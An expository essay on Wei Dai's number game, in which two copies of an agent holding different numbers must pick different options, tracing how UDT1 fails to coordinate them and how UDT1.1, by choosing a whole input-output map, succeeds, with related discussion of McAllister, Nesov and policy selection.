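# Coordination between copies of an agent that receive different inputs, and the choice of a whole input-output map

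## The number game and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options with uncertain outcomes. Most of its textbook problems have a single chooser. A smaller literature, much of it written on the web forum LessWrong since 2009, deals with an agent that exists in several copies. The copies share a decision procedure and preferences, and each must act without seeing what the others do. If they all face the same situation, they will all act alike, and each can take that into account when choosing. The choice is harder when the copies observe different things before acting and the best result requires them to act differently.

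In February 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed his own decision theory on the forum the year before, posed roughly the smallest possible game with this difficulty.

### The game

Omega, a stock character in these puzzles, is a powerful being whose word the player can trust. It tells you that it has just copied you, and that one of the two copies holds the number 1 and the other the number 2. You hold the 1. Each copy must pick A or B without talking to the other. Omega pays each copy $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

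| | Copy with number 2 picks A | Copy with number 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy with number 1 picks A** | $0 each | $10 each |
| **Copy with number 1 picks B** | $10 each | $0 each |

Each cell holds one amount, which both copies receive. A selfish copy, which cares only about its own money, therefore ranks the four outcomes the same way as a generous copy, which cares about the total. The generous copy compares $20 with $0 where the selfish one compares $10 with $0. Neither copy can gain by outwitting the other, so the game's difficulty doesn't come from a conflict of interest.

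If the copies were allowed to talk, one message from either ("I'm taking A") would solve the problem, because the other would want to believe it and act on it. Without a message, each copy knows its own number, the rules, and that the other copy reasons as it does. It can work out the other's number, since there are only two numbers, but it cannot observe the other's choice.

Dai had come across the general pattern years earlier. In *SSA and game theory*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2002) returned to a puzzle in which two copies of one person each pick an option, and their choices determine which prizes that person wins. He had first treated it as a problem for one reasoner, which gave a bad result. He concluded that he had forgotten to apply game theory, the study of choices that affect one another. The puzzle needed it because more than one person was deciding, even though the deciders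 were copies with the same preferences. The number game is a simpler case, with two options and two payoffs.

The notation for such games also comes from Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which uses S for the decision procedure, X for its input and Y for its output. The input is everything the agent remembers and senses, but in the number game only the number, 1 or 2, matters. The output is the option the copy picks. "S(1) = A" means that the procedure outputs A when its input is 1.

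An input-output map is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs that a particular copy did not receive. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal account of Dai's proposals, defines it as a function *f* from the set of inputs to the set of outputs. With inputs 1 and 2 and outputs A and B, there are four such maps: A on both inputs, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, and B on 1 and A on 2. If the procedure involves no chance, both copies carry out the same map, and their outputs can differ only because their inputs do.

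### What the numbers are worth

Expected utility is the usual measure for comparing ways of playing when their results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In the number game, dollars can stand in for utility, so a one-half chance of $10 counts as $5.

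Suppose that both copies ignore their numbers. Nothing else distinguishes them, so they both pick A with the same probability *p*. Let each make its random choice independently, as if each tossed its own coin. The first copy picks A and the second picks B with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse happens with the same probability, so the chance that they differ is

2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)².

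The squared term is never negative, so the chance is at most one half, and it reaches one half only when *p* = ½. Each copy can then expect at most $5. If both copies pick A with probability *p* = 0.9, each expects $1.80. If both are certain to pick A, or both are certain to pick B, they get nothing. The $5 also depends on the copies' coins being independent. If the copying had duplicated a random-number generator, both copies would always draw the same result and earn $0.

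If the copies use their numbers, each can choose A with probability *p*₁ on input 1 and *p*₂ on input 2. The chance that they differ is then *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. Changing from a 0.9 probability of A on both inputs to *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1 raises the chance of success from 0.18 to 0.82 and the expected payment from $1.80 to $8.20. Setting *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 0 gives the map "A on 1, B on 2", which earns each copy $10 for certain, as does the opposite map.

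So the numbers are worth at least $5 to each copy. This is a little odd, because a copy learns nothing from its number about which option pays. The number is useful only because the other copy has a different one and both copies know this.

### Two standard theories of choice

The definition of expected utility doesn't specify which probabilities to use in the average, but they have to depend on the act somehow. The Stanford article gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Decision theorists agree that this is a mistake, but the two main schools disagree about what it means in general for the probability of an outcome to depend on an act.

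Evidential decision theorists use ordinary conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, paraphrases their rule as advice to take the actions you would be glad to learn you had taken.

Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it would cause, holding fixed everything it can't influence. Yudkowsky paraphrases their rule as taking the actions you expect to have a good physical effect on the world.

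The two rules usually agree, but they recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The example closest to the number game is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), each twin sits in a separate room and either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know that they reason in the same way. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin follows the same reasoning, so each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too. The Stanford article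 supports the causal theorist's choice, on the grounds that cooperating is a sign of a good result but does not help produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares favor cooperation, though not for the evidential theorist's reason.

A causal decision theorist who receives the number 1 in the number game has some probability *q* that the other copy picks A. Choosing A is then worth $10 × (1 − *q*) to her, and choosing B is worth $10 × *q*. She should pick A if *q* is below one half and B if it is above, and at exactly one half she has no reason to prefer either. This is correct, but it depends on *q*, and the theory as stated gives her no way to find *q*. The other copy has the same problem in predicting her choice.

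An evidential decision theorist instead needs the probability that the other copy picks B given that she picks A. This kind of probability is easy to estimate for the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are in the same position and reason in the same way, so they almost certainly do the same thing. The two copies in Dai's game also reason in the same way, but they start from different numbers, so it doesn't follow that they act alike.

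### Logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain what connects the two copies when no signal passes between them. Suppose that two well-functioning calculators, on opposite sides of the globe, both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one of them display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though neither machine affects the other. The inference is not certain, because a cosmic ray may have struck one of the circuits.

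The link holds because of what the machines compute. Links of this kind are called logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence", and in their usage two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. They use a second example to distinguish this from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

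Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a common cause in the calculators' shared history does not fully explain their correlation. Suppose two envelopes are packed on Earth and sent to Mars and Venus. Opening the one on Mars can reveal what is in the one on Venus, because the same packing determined both contents. Anyone who had watched the packing would learn nothing further from opening either. With the calculators, an observer could inspect the complete initial state of both machines, leaving nothing about their shared past unknown to her, and still not have worked out the sum. Reading one display would then tell her what the other shows, before any light could travel between them. By the standard rules for causal diagrams, complete knowledge of the initial states should have removed the correlation. Since it persists, Yudkowsky infers that the diagram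 is missing a common factor, the observer's uncertainty about the result of the abstract computation.

The argument shows that a causal diagram drawn in the usual way leaves out some links. It does not settle whether a rational agent should act on those links, and causal decision theorists say the agent should not.

The calculators are an imperfect model of the number game because they do the same sum. The copies are more like two calculators of the same make, one computing 6288 + 1048 and the other 6288 + 1049. Their displays are still connected, since both follow the rules of addition, but to work out one display from the other, you need to know how the answer changes with the input as well as that the machines work alike. *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows for links looser than sameness. Dai's examples include a program that always returns the first bit of what S returns, and another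 that agrees with S on only some inputs. In his game, the link is between S(1) and S(2), two results of one procedure that has not yet been specified.

### Finding the answer and finding the algorithm

People find this game easy. A player with the number 1 is likely to think that 1 goes with A and 2 goes with B, trust that her copy will think so too, and pick A. Her reasoning has a small gap, because "B on 1, A on 2" would work just as well, and if the copies follow different maps, they both pick the same option and get nothing. But pairing first with first is so natural, and the other player is so similar, that hardly anyone would hesitate.

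Several readers of Dai's post responded by solving the game, and one explained in detail how he had done it. Dai replied that they had missed the point. He wanted to know whether an agent could reach the right choice by considering logical dependence alone, and more broadly which general algorithm would solve this decision problem along with every other that an agent might face. He did not think the game itself was hard or confusing, as Newcomb's problem is (the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes over which causal and evidential theorists first disagreed), and he had given a method for winning it in the post. He complained that when someone posts a decision problem, people tend to describe how they would decide rather than how to design the algorithm.

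One reader objected that one just wants to make the right decisions. That is a fair answer for a player who will meet this game once, but it is less useful to someone who has to write the procedure in advance. The procedure "on 1 output A, on 2 output B" wins Dai's game every time, but loses every time if Omega pays the copies for matching instead. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a rule that always takes the option earliest in the alphabet. It does very well in a world where a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it, and badly almost everywhere else, so its success there is no reason to adopt it.

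Another reader suggested that an expected utility maximiser would do fine with the right habit for breaking ties, and that an agent without this habit would try to acquire it if it expected such games. Someone objected that the theory now amounted to "decide to use the best decision theory". Dai had ruled out that kind of answer in 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the position of a decision algorithm that has its own source code S and an input X and must return some Y. "Run S" does not count as advice, because the question is what S should be.

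Dai's candidate for S was the theory in that essay, which he later named UDT1. In UDT1, each copy looks for the best output for the input it has received, taking into account its logical links to other copies. Dai had assumed that copies choosing this way would together carry out the best map, without anyone having to specify it. He posed the number game because it looked like a counterexample.

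## Choosing the output for the input received

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai builds UDT1 around the question of what would follow if the decision procedure S, on input X, returned the output Y rather than some other output Z. Most directly, every program that calls S with input X would receive Y. An agent that knows something about such a program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects "computational consequences". "Logical consequences" are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S but contain something logically equivalent to it. Dai treats physical events the same way, because he regards the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent's preferences about the world are then preferences about how that program runs.

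### The procedure

An agent may not know which program describes its world, so UDT1 works with a list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on. An execution history is a complete record of one way a program could run. E stands for a combination of histories, one for each program on the list, and a utility function U assigns a number to every such combination. When an input arrives, UDT1 goes through four steps:

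1. Take the input X and list the possible outputs.
2. For each output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X. Under that supposition, the mathematical intuition function M gives each combination E a probability, M(X, Y, E). For any one X and Y these probabilities add up to 1.
3. Multiply the utility of each combination by its probability and add up the results: EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), where the sum runs over all combinations E.
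4. Return the output with the highest total.

The notation is McAllister's and restates Dai's formula. Dai presented the search through every output as a simplification and expected a real agent to find the best output in some cleverer way.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in step 2. No agent can work out everything that follows from its own choice, so it has to guess at some mathematical facts, and nobody had a settled theory of how to assign probabilities to such guesses. Dai assumed a subroutine that supplies them, and he described the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. McAllister points out in a footnote that the inner workings of M are therefore not part of the formalism. The function needs enough information about the programs to assign probabilities to their histories, but Dai does not specify how it gets that information. Two agents can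 both follow UDT1 exactly and still act differently because they have different intuition functions.

UDT1 also omits a step that most theories include, in which the agent discards the histories that conflict with its input and rescales the probabilities of the rest. UDT1 uses the input only when it supposes that S returns Y *on X*. If a program neither calls S with X nor depends on S's answer to X in some less direct way, it will run identically whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can ignore it.

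### The case for it

Dai's first example, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov called counterfactual mugging, shows why the missing step matters. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent has to decide whether to pay.

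An agent that updates on the coin will refuse, since it can no longer get the $10,000. UDT1 still considers both outcomes of the toss. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays has $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying has the higher average with Dai's numbers as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. A programmer who built the agent before the toss and expected to keep its earnings would want it to pay.

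Dai also wanted to show that an agent can learn from what it sees without explicitly updating. In another example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn. In Dai's sample run, which begins with two red balls, the right answers are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8, the same as for an agent that updates on each draw. UDT1 reaches them by choosing the output with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

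Dai suggests a cruder method for an agent that cannot deduce this. The agent can generate many random functions from past draws to predictions, compute the average score of each, and look for a good one. This method scores whole functions, while the official rule scores one output at a time. Dai did not comment on the difference because he expected the two to agree.

The twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma also get the outcome Dai would want. If both have the same input X, the world program calls S on X twice, and both calls return the same output. M can therefore give zero probability to every history in which one twin cooperates and the other defects. Of the two outcomes left, joint cooperation is better than joint defection. Supposing that S cooperates on X determines what both twins do. In the number game, supposing that S returns A on input 1 determines only what copy 1 does. Copy 2's act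 depends on S(2), so M has to assign probabilities to the possible values of S(2).

### Matching outputs or opposite outputs

The number game has four possible histories, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is copy 1's pick and the second is copy 2's. If copy 1 considers picking A, it can rule out BA and BB, but it still has to work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai thought the answer was unclear, and argued that neither of the two obvious answers can be right.

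Suppose first that the outputs match, so that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The rules are the same for A and B, so S(1) = B also implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 then expects $0 from either option. If it breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, it outputs A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also outputs A, so both get nothing, as they expected. Dai regarded this as plainly wrong, and it is, because a two-line program would win the game every time.

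The supposition that the outputs match has some basis, though. Dai himself had defended reasoning that leads to it. He argued that when an agent imagines choosing an option, it should imagine that this option had the higher expected utility. A very similar agent facing the same decision would then also find that option better and choose it. This reasoning is useful when similar agents need to act alike. In the number game, it leads copy 1 to conclude that copy 2 will pick whichever option copy 1 picks.

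Now suppose the outputs are opposite, so that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Copy 1 expects $10 from either option, so it is again indifferent and might as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. This time each copy expected $10 but gets nothing.

Symmetry produces the tie in both arguments, because whatever M infers from A it must also infer from B with the letters exchanged. A tie-breaking rule that ignores the number gives both copies the same output, so they fail. If the copies broke ties by tossing independent coins, they would succeed half the time. They would always succeed with the rule "take the first option if your number is 1 and the last if it is 2", but that rule is itself a map from inputs to outputs, and somebody would have had to choose it because it makes the copies succeed.

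### Independent outputs

Dai leaves out the case where S(1) and S(2) are independent, so that copy 1's pick gives no information about copy 2's. His formula covers this case too, and the result takes only a few lines to derive.

Let *q* be the probability that copy 1 gives to copy 2 picking A. Since the outputs are independent, *q* is the same whichever option copy 1 considers. Without a link between the outputs, UDT1 has nothing to add to the causal decision theorist's rule, so copy 1 picks A if *q* is below one half and B if *q* is above. Copy 2 has its own belief *p* about the chance that copy 1 picks A, and it follows the same rule. The result depends on the two beliefs together:

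| | *p* below ½: copy 2 picks A | *p* above ½: copy 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| ***q* below ½: copy 1 picks A** | $0 each | $10 each |
| ***q* above ½: copy 1 picks B** | $10 each | $0 each |

The copies succeed only if *p* and *q* fall on opposite sides of one half. This table has the same pattern as the game, so to make different picks, the copies now need different beliefs.

A small difference is enough. If *q* is 0.49 and *p* is 0.51, copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and each receives $10 for certain, though each had expected only $5.10. But two copies that share a sensible belief can do very badly. Suppose both notice that people tend to favour the first option on a list, and conclude that the other copy will pick A with probability 0.6. Each then picks B, expecting $6, and they get nothing.

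Copies with the same evidence about each other will probably end up in that position. All copy 1 knows about copy 2 is that it runs the same procedure on the other number, and copy 2 knows the same about copy 1. *p* and *q* will be equal unless M treats the numbers 1 and 2 differently.

One condition covers both of the suppositions that Dai considers and the independent case. Let *a* be the probability that copy 2 picks A if copy 1 picks A, and let *b* be the probability that copy 2 picks A if copy 1 picks B. Then A is worth $10 × (1 − *a*) to copy 1 and B is worth $10 × *b*, so copy 1 picks A when *a* + *b* is less than 1. If the outputs match, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and if they are opposite, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, so A and B tie. If the outputs are independent, *a* and *b* both equal *q*, so copy 1 picks A when *q* is less than one half.

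Written this way, Dai's argument is stronger than he made it. Symmetry between A and B requires the chance of a match to be the same whichever option copy 1 picks. That chance is *a* if copy 1 picks A and 1 − *b* if it picks B, so *a* + *b* = 1 however strong the link between the copies is. For example, if copy 1 thinks the outputs are 70 per cent likely to match, A and B are each worth $3 to it. An intuition function that treats A and B alike therefore always leaves both copies with a tie. To avoid the tie, a function has to favour one letter, and to guarantee a win, it must lead copy 1 to one letter and copy 2 to the other.

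### A failure without a tie

A second game shows that UDT1 needs more than a better way to break ties. An organiser tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. The organiser also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. The agent gets the amount it chose if the two choices match, and nothing otherwise.

The agent should say $20 on both heads and tails. Unlike the number game, this game has a single best map, so there is no tie to break.

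UDT1 can still miss the $20 outcome. Suppose the agent has seen heads and gives probability *r* to its twin choosing $20 after tails, whatever it chooses itself. Choosing $20 then has an expected value of $20 × *r*, and choosing $10 has an expected value of $10 × (1 − *r*), so $10 is better whenever *r* is less than one third. With *r* = 0.2, for instance, choosing $10 is worth $8 and choosing $20 is worth $4. If the agent would hold the same belief after tails, it chooses $10 there too. It then gets only $10, half of what it could have received, even though it was right to expect its twin to be cautious.

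An agent using UDT1 can expect its copy to choose badly because the formalism doesn't specify what probability to start with for the procedure's output on another input. The agent needs that probability while it is still using the same procedure to decide, so it can't look up the answer.

In the coin game, an agent that is sure its twin's output will match its own compares $20 with $10 and takes the $20. In the number game, the same belief makes both options worth nothing. So giving UDT1 a fixed assumption that copies act alike, or that they act differently, does not work in general, because which assumption helps depends on what the game rewards.

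Some people on the forum interpret UDT1 more strictly. In their version the agent has no probabilities and acts only on what it can prove, such as "if S returns A on input 1, the utility is 10". This version has trouble even when both copies prefer one of the two winning maps. If "A on 1, B on 2" paid each copy $12 in the number game and the reverse still paid $10, copy 1 could not easily prove anything about what A would earn it, since the payment also depends on S(2).

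UDT1 with probabilities can do better here. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to pick A or B, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, while copy 2 values A at $5 and B at $6. Copy 1 therefore picks A, copy 2 picks B, and they receive $12. The two versions of UDT1 differ only in how they judge the consequences of an output, so it is hard to say what UDT1 does in a game without describing its intuition function.

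### A winning intuition function

McAllister took this as a defence of UDT1. In a discussion on the forum he set out the number game in his own notation and looked for an intuition function that would make the original procedure succeed. Some of the entries follow from the meaning of the histories. If copy 1 returns B, for instance, the history AA cannot occur. He was free to choose the others, and he chose these. The last column counts the total that Omega pays the two copies:

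| Supposition | AA | AB | BA | BB | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S returns A on input 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| **S returns B on input 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| **S returns A on input 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| **S returns B on input 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

Copy 1 compares $20 for A with $0 for B and outputs A. Copy 2 compares $0 for A with $20 for B and outputs B. The history is AB, and both copies get paid. Every step follows the UDT1 procedure, and neither copy has to break a tie.

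McAllister added that the function makes sense in its own right. If someone interfered with copy 1 to make it output B and changed nothing else, copy 2 would still output B. The result would be BB, as the table gives for the supposition that S returns B on input 1.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided which outputs he wanted and then written an intuition function that contained them. The same method would "prove" that some UDT1 agent does well in any situation, and also that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. Nesov was right. If we change the last two rows of the table so that A on input 2 leads to BA and B on input 2 leads to BB, copy 2 expects $20 from A and nothing from B, so it outputs A. Copy 1 still outputs A, so the copies earn nothing. The altered table satisfies the formal requirements as well as the original does.

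McAllister replied that he was offering an existence proof. Dai had never explained where the mathematical intuition comes from, and McAllister didn't claim to either. He argued that one could build an agent with this function, and that it would count as a UDT1 agent and win the number game, so nobody would have to move to UDT1.1 to find such an agent.

This is correct as a point about the formalism, and it means that Dai's two cases prove only that a UDT1 agent fails if its intuition function treats A and B symmetrically and its tie-breaking rule ignores the input. But McAllister's table does not answer Dai's question, which was whether the copies could succeed by considering logical dependence alone. In the table, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will output B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will output A. This is the independent case with *q* = 0 and *p* = 1. The copies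 succeed because they hold suitable beliefs about each other, and the link between their outputs plays no part in the calculation.

### Conditions on the function

McAllister then tried to meet the charge of cheating. He proposed three conditions on an intuition function, none of which refers to winning:

- The function is certain which history would follow from each output.
- It is accurate, so that an agent which expects a given utility from its choice actually receives it.
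- It is accurate about interference. If someone forced one copy to change its output and left the other copy alone, the history that resulted would be the one the function had predicted.

He then went through every function that satisfies the first condition. Since the function is certain, copy 1 can hold only four views about copy 2:

| Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will output | Copy 1's choice | Result of the test |
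|---|---|---|
| B, whatever copy 1 does | A | Passes, and the copies earn $10 each |
| A, whatever copy 1 does | B | Passes, and the copies earn $10 each |
| The same as copy 1 | Tie at $0 | Fails: copy 1 expects nothing but gets paid |
| The opposite of copy 1 | Tie at the full payment | Fails: it mispredicts the result of interference |

The entry for matching outputs differs from Dai's argument, in which two copies with that belief earn nothing. McAllister applies the third condition to copy 2 as well, so copy 2 must correctly predict what will happen given copy 1's actual output. It therefore picks the other letter, which makes copy 1's pessimistic expectation false.

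So the conditions eliminate both of Dai's suppositions, and every function that meets them wins the game. They improve on the first table because McAllister could state them without knowing the winning outputs. They work because the third condition makes each copy treat the other's output as fixed. If two copies pick the same letter, either could do better by switching, so they cannot both meet that condition. The conditions pick out the Nash equilibria, and in the number game both of the equilibria without random choice are good ones.

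The method does not work in the coin game. Suppose an agent is certain that its twin will say $10 whatever the agent itself says. The agent says $10, expects $10 and gets $10. If someone forced it to say $20, it would disagree with its twin and get nothing, as it had predicted. The function meets all three of McAllister's conditions, but the agent gets only half the money it could have had. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general, and said he would not be surprised by a game in which the third condition ruled out every winning agent.

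Nesov was not satisfied even with the number game, where two functions survive the tests, one leading to AB and the other to BA. He asked which of them the agent would actually have. He also rejected the demand for certainty. He understood a mathematical intuition as a general algorithm that analyzes the world program and estimates what would happen under each output. Its probabilities should change as it gets more computing time, and no one should set them by hand for a particular game. He could not see how such an algorithm, given only the rules of the number game, could logically infer that copy 2 will output B, so he thought it should be uncertain. He allowed that it might have information that shifted its probabilities a little, perhaps by enough to solve the problem. The threshold derivation supports this, provided that the shift is in opposite directions for copy 1 and copy 2.

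Nesov also did not think UDT1 had been refuted. He saw the theory as unfinished science, and thought a UDT1 agent's failure shows only that people do not yet understand what mathematical intuition should be. It was clear to him how an agent that has not yet seen its number can control both copies, since both will carry out its decision, but far from clear how a copy that has seen the 1 can control a copy that has seen the 2. He had no solution in which the copies coordinate after seeing their numbers, but he expected one to exist, because two agents with nothing in common can face the same coordination problem, and they have no shared earlier self to decide for them.

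According to McAllister, the agent's builder could choose its function by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. That would work, and it is enough for anyone who only wants an agent that wins. But the two remaining functions differ only in which copy takes A. A builder who picks one has decided what the agent will do on both input 1 and input 2 before either copy receives its number.

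## Choosing a whole input-output map

Dai's fix was to have the agent make that decision itself. He had often described UDT1's solutions as if the agent found the best function from inputs to outputs and then applied it to its own input. In his revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent explicitly searches over these functions.

### The procedure

When an input X arrives, a UDT1.1 agent goes through five steps:

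1. Put X aside without using it.
2. List the input-output maps that the agent could carry out.
3. For each map f, suppose that the agent's procedure carries out f wherever it runs, and work out what would then happen in the world programs the agent cares about.
4. Choose the map with the best consequences, f∗.
5. Take up X again and return f∗(X), the output that f∗ assigns to it.

McAllister writes this in almost the same notation as UDT1:

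| | UDT1 | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent compares** | Outputs Y for the input X | Maps f from inputs to outputs |
| **Intuition function** | M(X, Y, E) | M(f, E) |
| **Expected utility** | EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E) | EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) |
| **What the agent returns** | The Y with the highest EU_X(Y) | f∗(X), where f∗ has the highest EU(f) |

Both sums run over all combinations E of execution histories, and the utilities U(E) stay the same. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as in E if the agent carried out f. McAllister's version also needs a set of candidate maps, which he describes as the ones the algorithm may be implementing, for all it knows.

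The important change in UDT1.1 is that X appears only in the last step. In UDT1, X is part of the expected utility, so copies with different inputs maximise different quantities. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers f∗ never has to calculate another expected utility, because it can look up its output for any input.

UDT1.1 also relies less on the intuition function M. A map already includes both S(1) and S(2), so M no longer has to estimate how one is related to the other. M is still needed in other problems, for instance when a predictor runs a program that resembles S but doesn't call it. M then has to estimate what that program would do if the agent carried out f.

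### The four maps

In the number game the agent has four maps to compare:

| Map | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | A | A | $0 |
| **f₂** | B | B | $0 |
| **f₃** | A | B | $10 |
| **f₄** | B | A | $10 |

The last column follows from the rules of the game. If both copies carry out f₃, the history is AB and each copy receives $10, so M(f₃, AB) = 1. Each of the other three maps also leads to a single history.

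f₃ and f₄ are equally good, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule. Dai's agent takes f₃, the first of the two on its list. The copy with the number 1 then returns f₃(1) = A. The copy with the number 2 has gone through the same list and found the same values. It also takes f₃, and returns f₃(2) = B. Each copy gets the $10 it expected.

The UDT1 copies also broke a tie by taking the first item on their list, but they earned nothing. The items on their list were outputs, so both copies produced the same output. The items on the UDT1.1 list are maps, and when both copies take f₃ they produce different outputs, so the same tie-breaking rule works.

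The coin game from the previous section, in which an agent and its simulated twin choose between $10 and $20 and are paid only if they agree, has a single best map. "Say $20 on both heads and tails" is worth $20, "say $10 on both" is worth $10, and the two mixed maps are worth nothing. A UDT1.1 agent therefore says $20 without having to form an expectation about its twin.

The variant of the number game that pays $12 for f₃ and $10 for f₄ also has no tie. This matters because some forum readers suspected that UDT1.1 was only UDT1 with a convenient way to break ties. The agent that acts only on proofs has trouble with this game under UDT1, but under UDT1.1 the proof is easy because "both copies carry out f₃" determines the payment.

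### Why both copies choose the same map

A UDT1.1 copy doesn't use its number when it lists the maps, evaluates them or breaks the tie. The copies have the same code, preferences and description of the game, so they do the same calculation and choose the same map. Each copy then uses its number to look up its own action in that map. Under UDT1, the copies did different calculations, and each had to infer the other's result from its own.

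Logical dependence still matters here, because the agent evaluates f₃ by supposing that both copies carry it out, though neither can cause the other to do anything. A causal decision theorist who has already become one of two copies could compare the four maps, but she would treat the other copy's pick as fixed, with some probability *q* of being A. To the copy with the number 1, f₁ and f₃ would then be worth the same, because both have her pick A. She would end up with the same rule that depends on *q*.

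The tie-breaking rule shows how much depends on the copies' doing the same calculation. Suppose that each copy finds f₃ and f₄ equally good and tosses its own coin to choose between them:

| | Copy 2 takes f₄ and outputs A | Copy 2 takes f₃ and outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 takes f₃ and outputs A** | $0 each | $10 each |
| **Copy 1 takes f₄ and outputs B** | $10 each | $0 each |

The copies choose the same map half the time, so each can expect $5, the same as if they ignored their numbers and tossed coins between A and B. The calculation gave $10 for f₃, which is correct if both copies carry it out. But a copy that chooses between the maps by a private coin toss can't count on the other copy to carry out the same one.

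A biased coin is better. If each copy takes f₃ with probability *r*, the chance that they take the same map is

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = ½ + 2(*r* − ½)².

This probability is lowest when *r* = ½ and rises to 1 as *r* approaches 0 or 1. With *r* = 0.9, each copy can expect $8.20. A shared random-number generator would solve the problem here, because two copies that draw the same random map always earn $10. For copies that ignore their numbers, however, sharing a generator guarantees failure.

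The copies can also fail without any randomness. Suppose the copy with the number 1 lists f₃ before f₄, the copy with the number 2 lists f₄ before f₃, and each takes the first good map on its list. Then both output A and get nothing. The same thing happens if both follow the rule "among the best maps, take one that gives me A", because the copy with the number 1 takes f₃ and the copy with the number 2 takes f₄. The copies share this rule, but it uses the input, so the agent has to leave its input out of the tie-breaking as well as out of the expected utilities.

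### Policy selection

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) recommend choosing between maps for a different reason. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they call a map from observations to actions a policy, and use the term "policy selection" for any decision theory that compares policies rather than actions. Their main example has a single agent, which trades on the stock market, and a blackmailer who can predict it.

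A blackmailer has a computer virus that would cost him and an agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the agent has a day to stop it by paying $100 million. He is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If the virus is out, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. The blackmailer can predict this, so he releases the virus. An agent that compares policies sees that it would lose $100 million under a policy of paying if the virus is out, and nothing under a policy of refusing, because the blackmailer would then not release the virus, so it adopts the policy of refusing.

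Soares and Fallenstein say that the two ways of choosing usually agree, and that policy selection does better whenever they differ. An agent that compares policies can always choose to respond to its observations in the ordinary way, but it can also choose policies that aren't available to an agent that always responds that way.

The same argument covers the number game. Whatever two copies do separately, their outputs match one of the four maps. If they choose at random, their expected payment is an average of the four maps' payments, which can't exceed the largest of them. So two copies that carry out the best map do at least as well as two copies that choose separately. This assumes that the agent has evaluated the maps correctly and that both copies carry out the one it picks.

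The blackmail case doesn't show that an agent needs to choose a whole map, though. Only one input matters, the news that the virus is out, and UDT1 already handles it. The blackmailer correctly predicts what S returns on that input and releases the virus only if it is "pay", so UDT1 refuses. The case gives a reason to be updateless, which means continuing to consider possibilities that an observation rules out. The number game gives a reason to choose the outputs for several inputs together. "Policy selection" covers both ideas, but an agent can be updateless without choosing its outputs together.

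Soares and Fallenstein also argue that comparing policies is not enough if the agent evaluates them by their causal effects. In a harder version of the case, the blackmailer predicts the agent's behaviour from a stolen copy of its original source code, and the agent may rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides. A causal agent that compares policies still pays, because it treats the stolen copy's behaviour as something it can't affect. The causal theorist in the number game treated the other copy's behaviour the same way.

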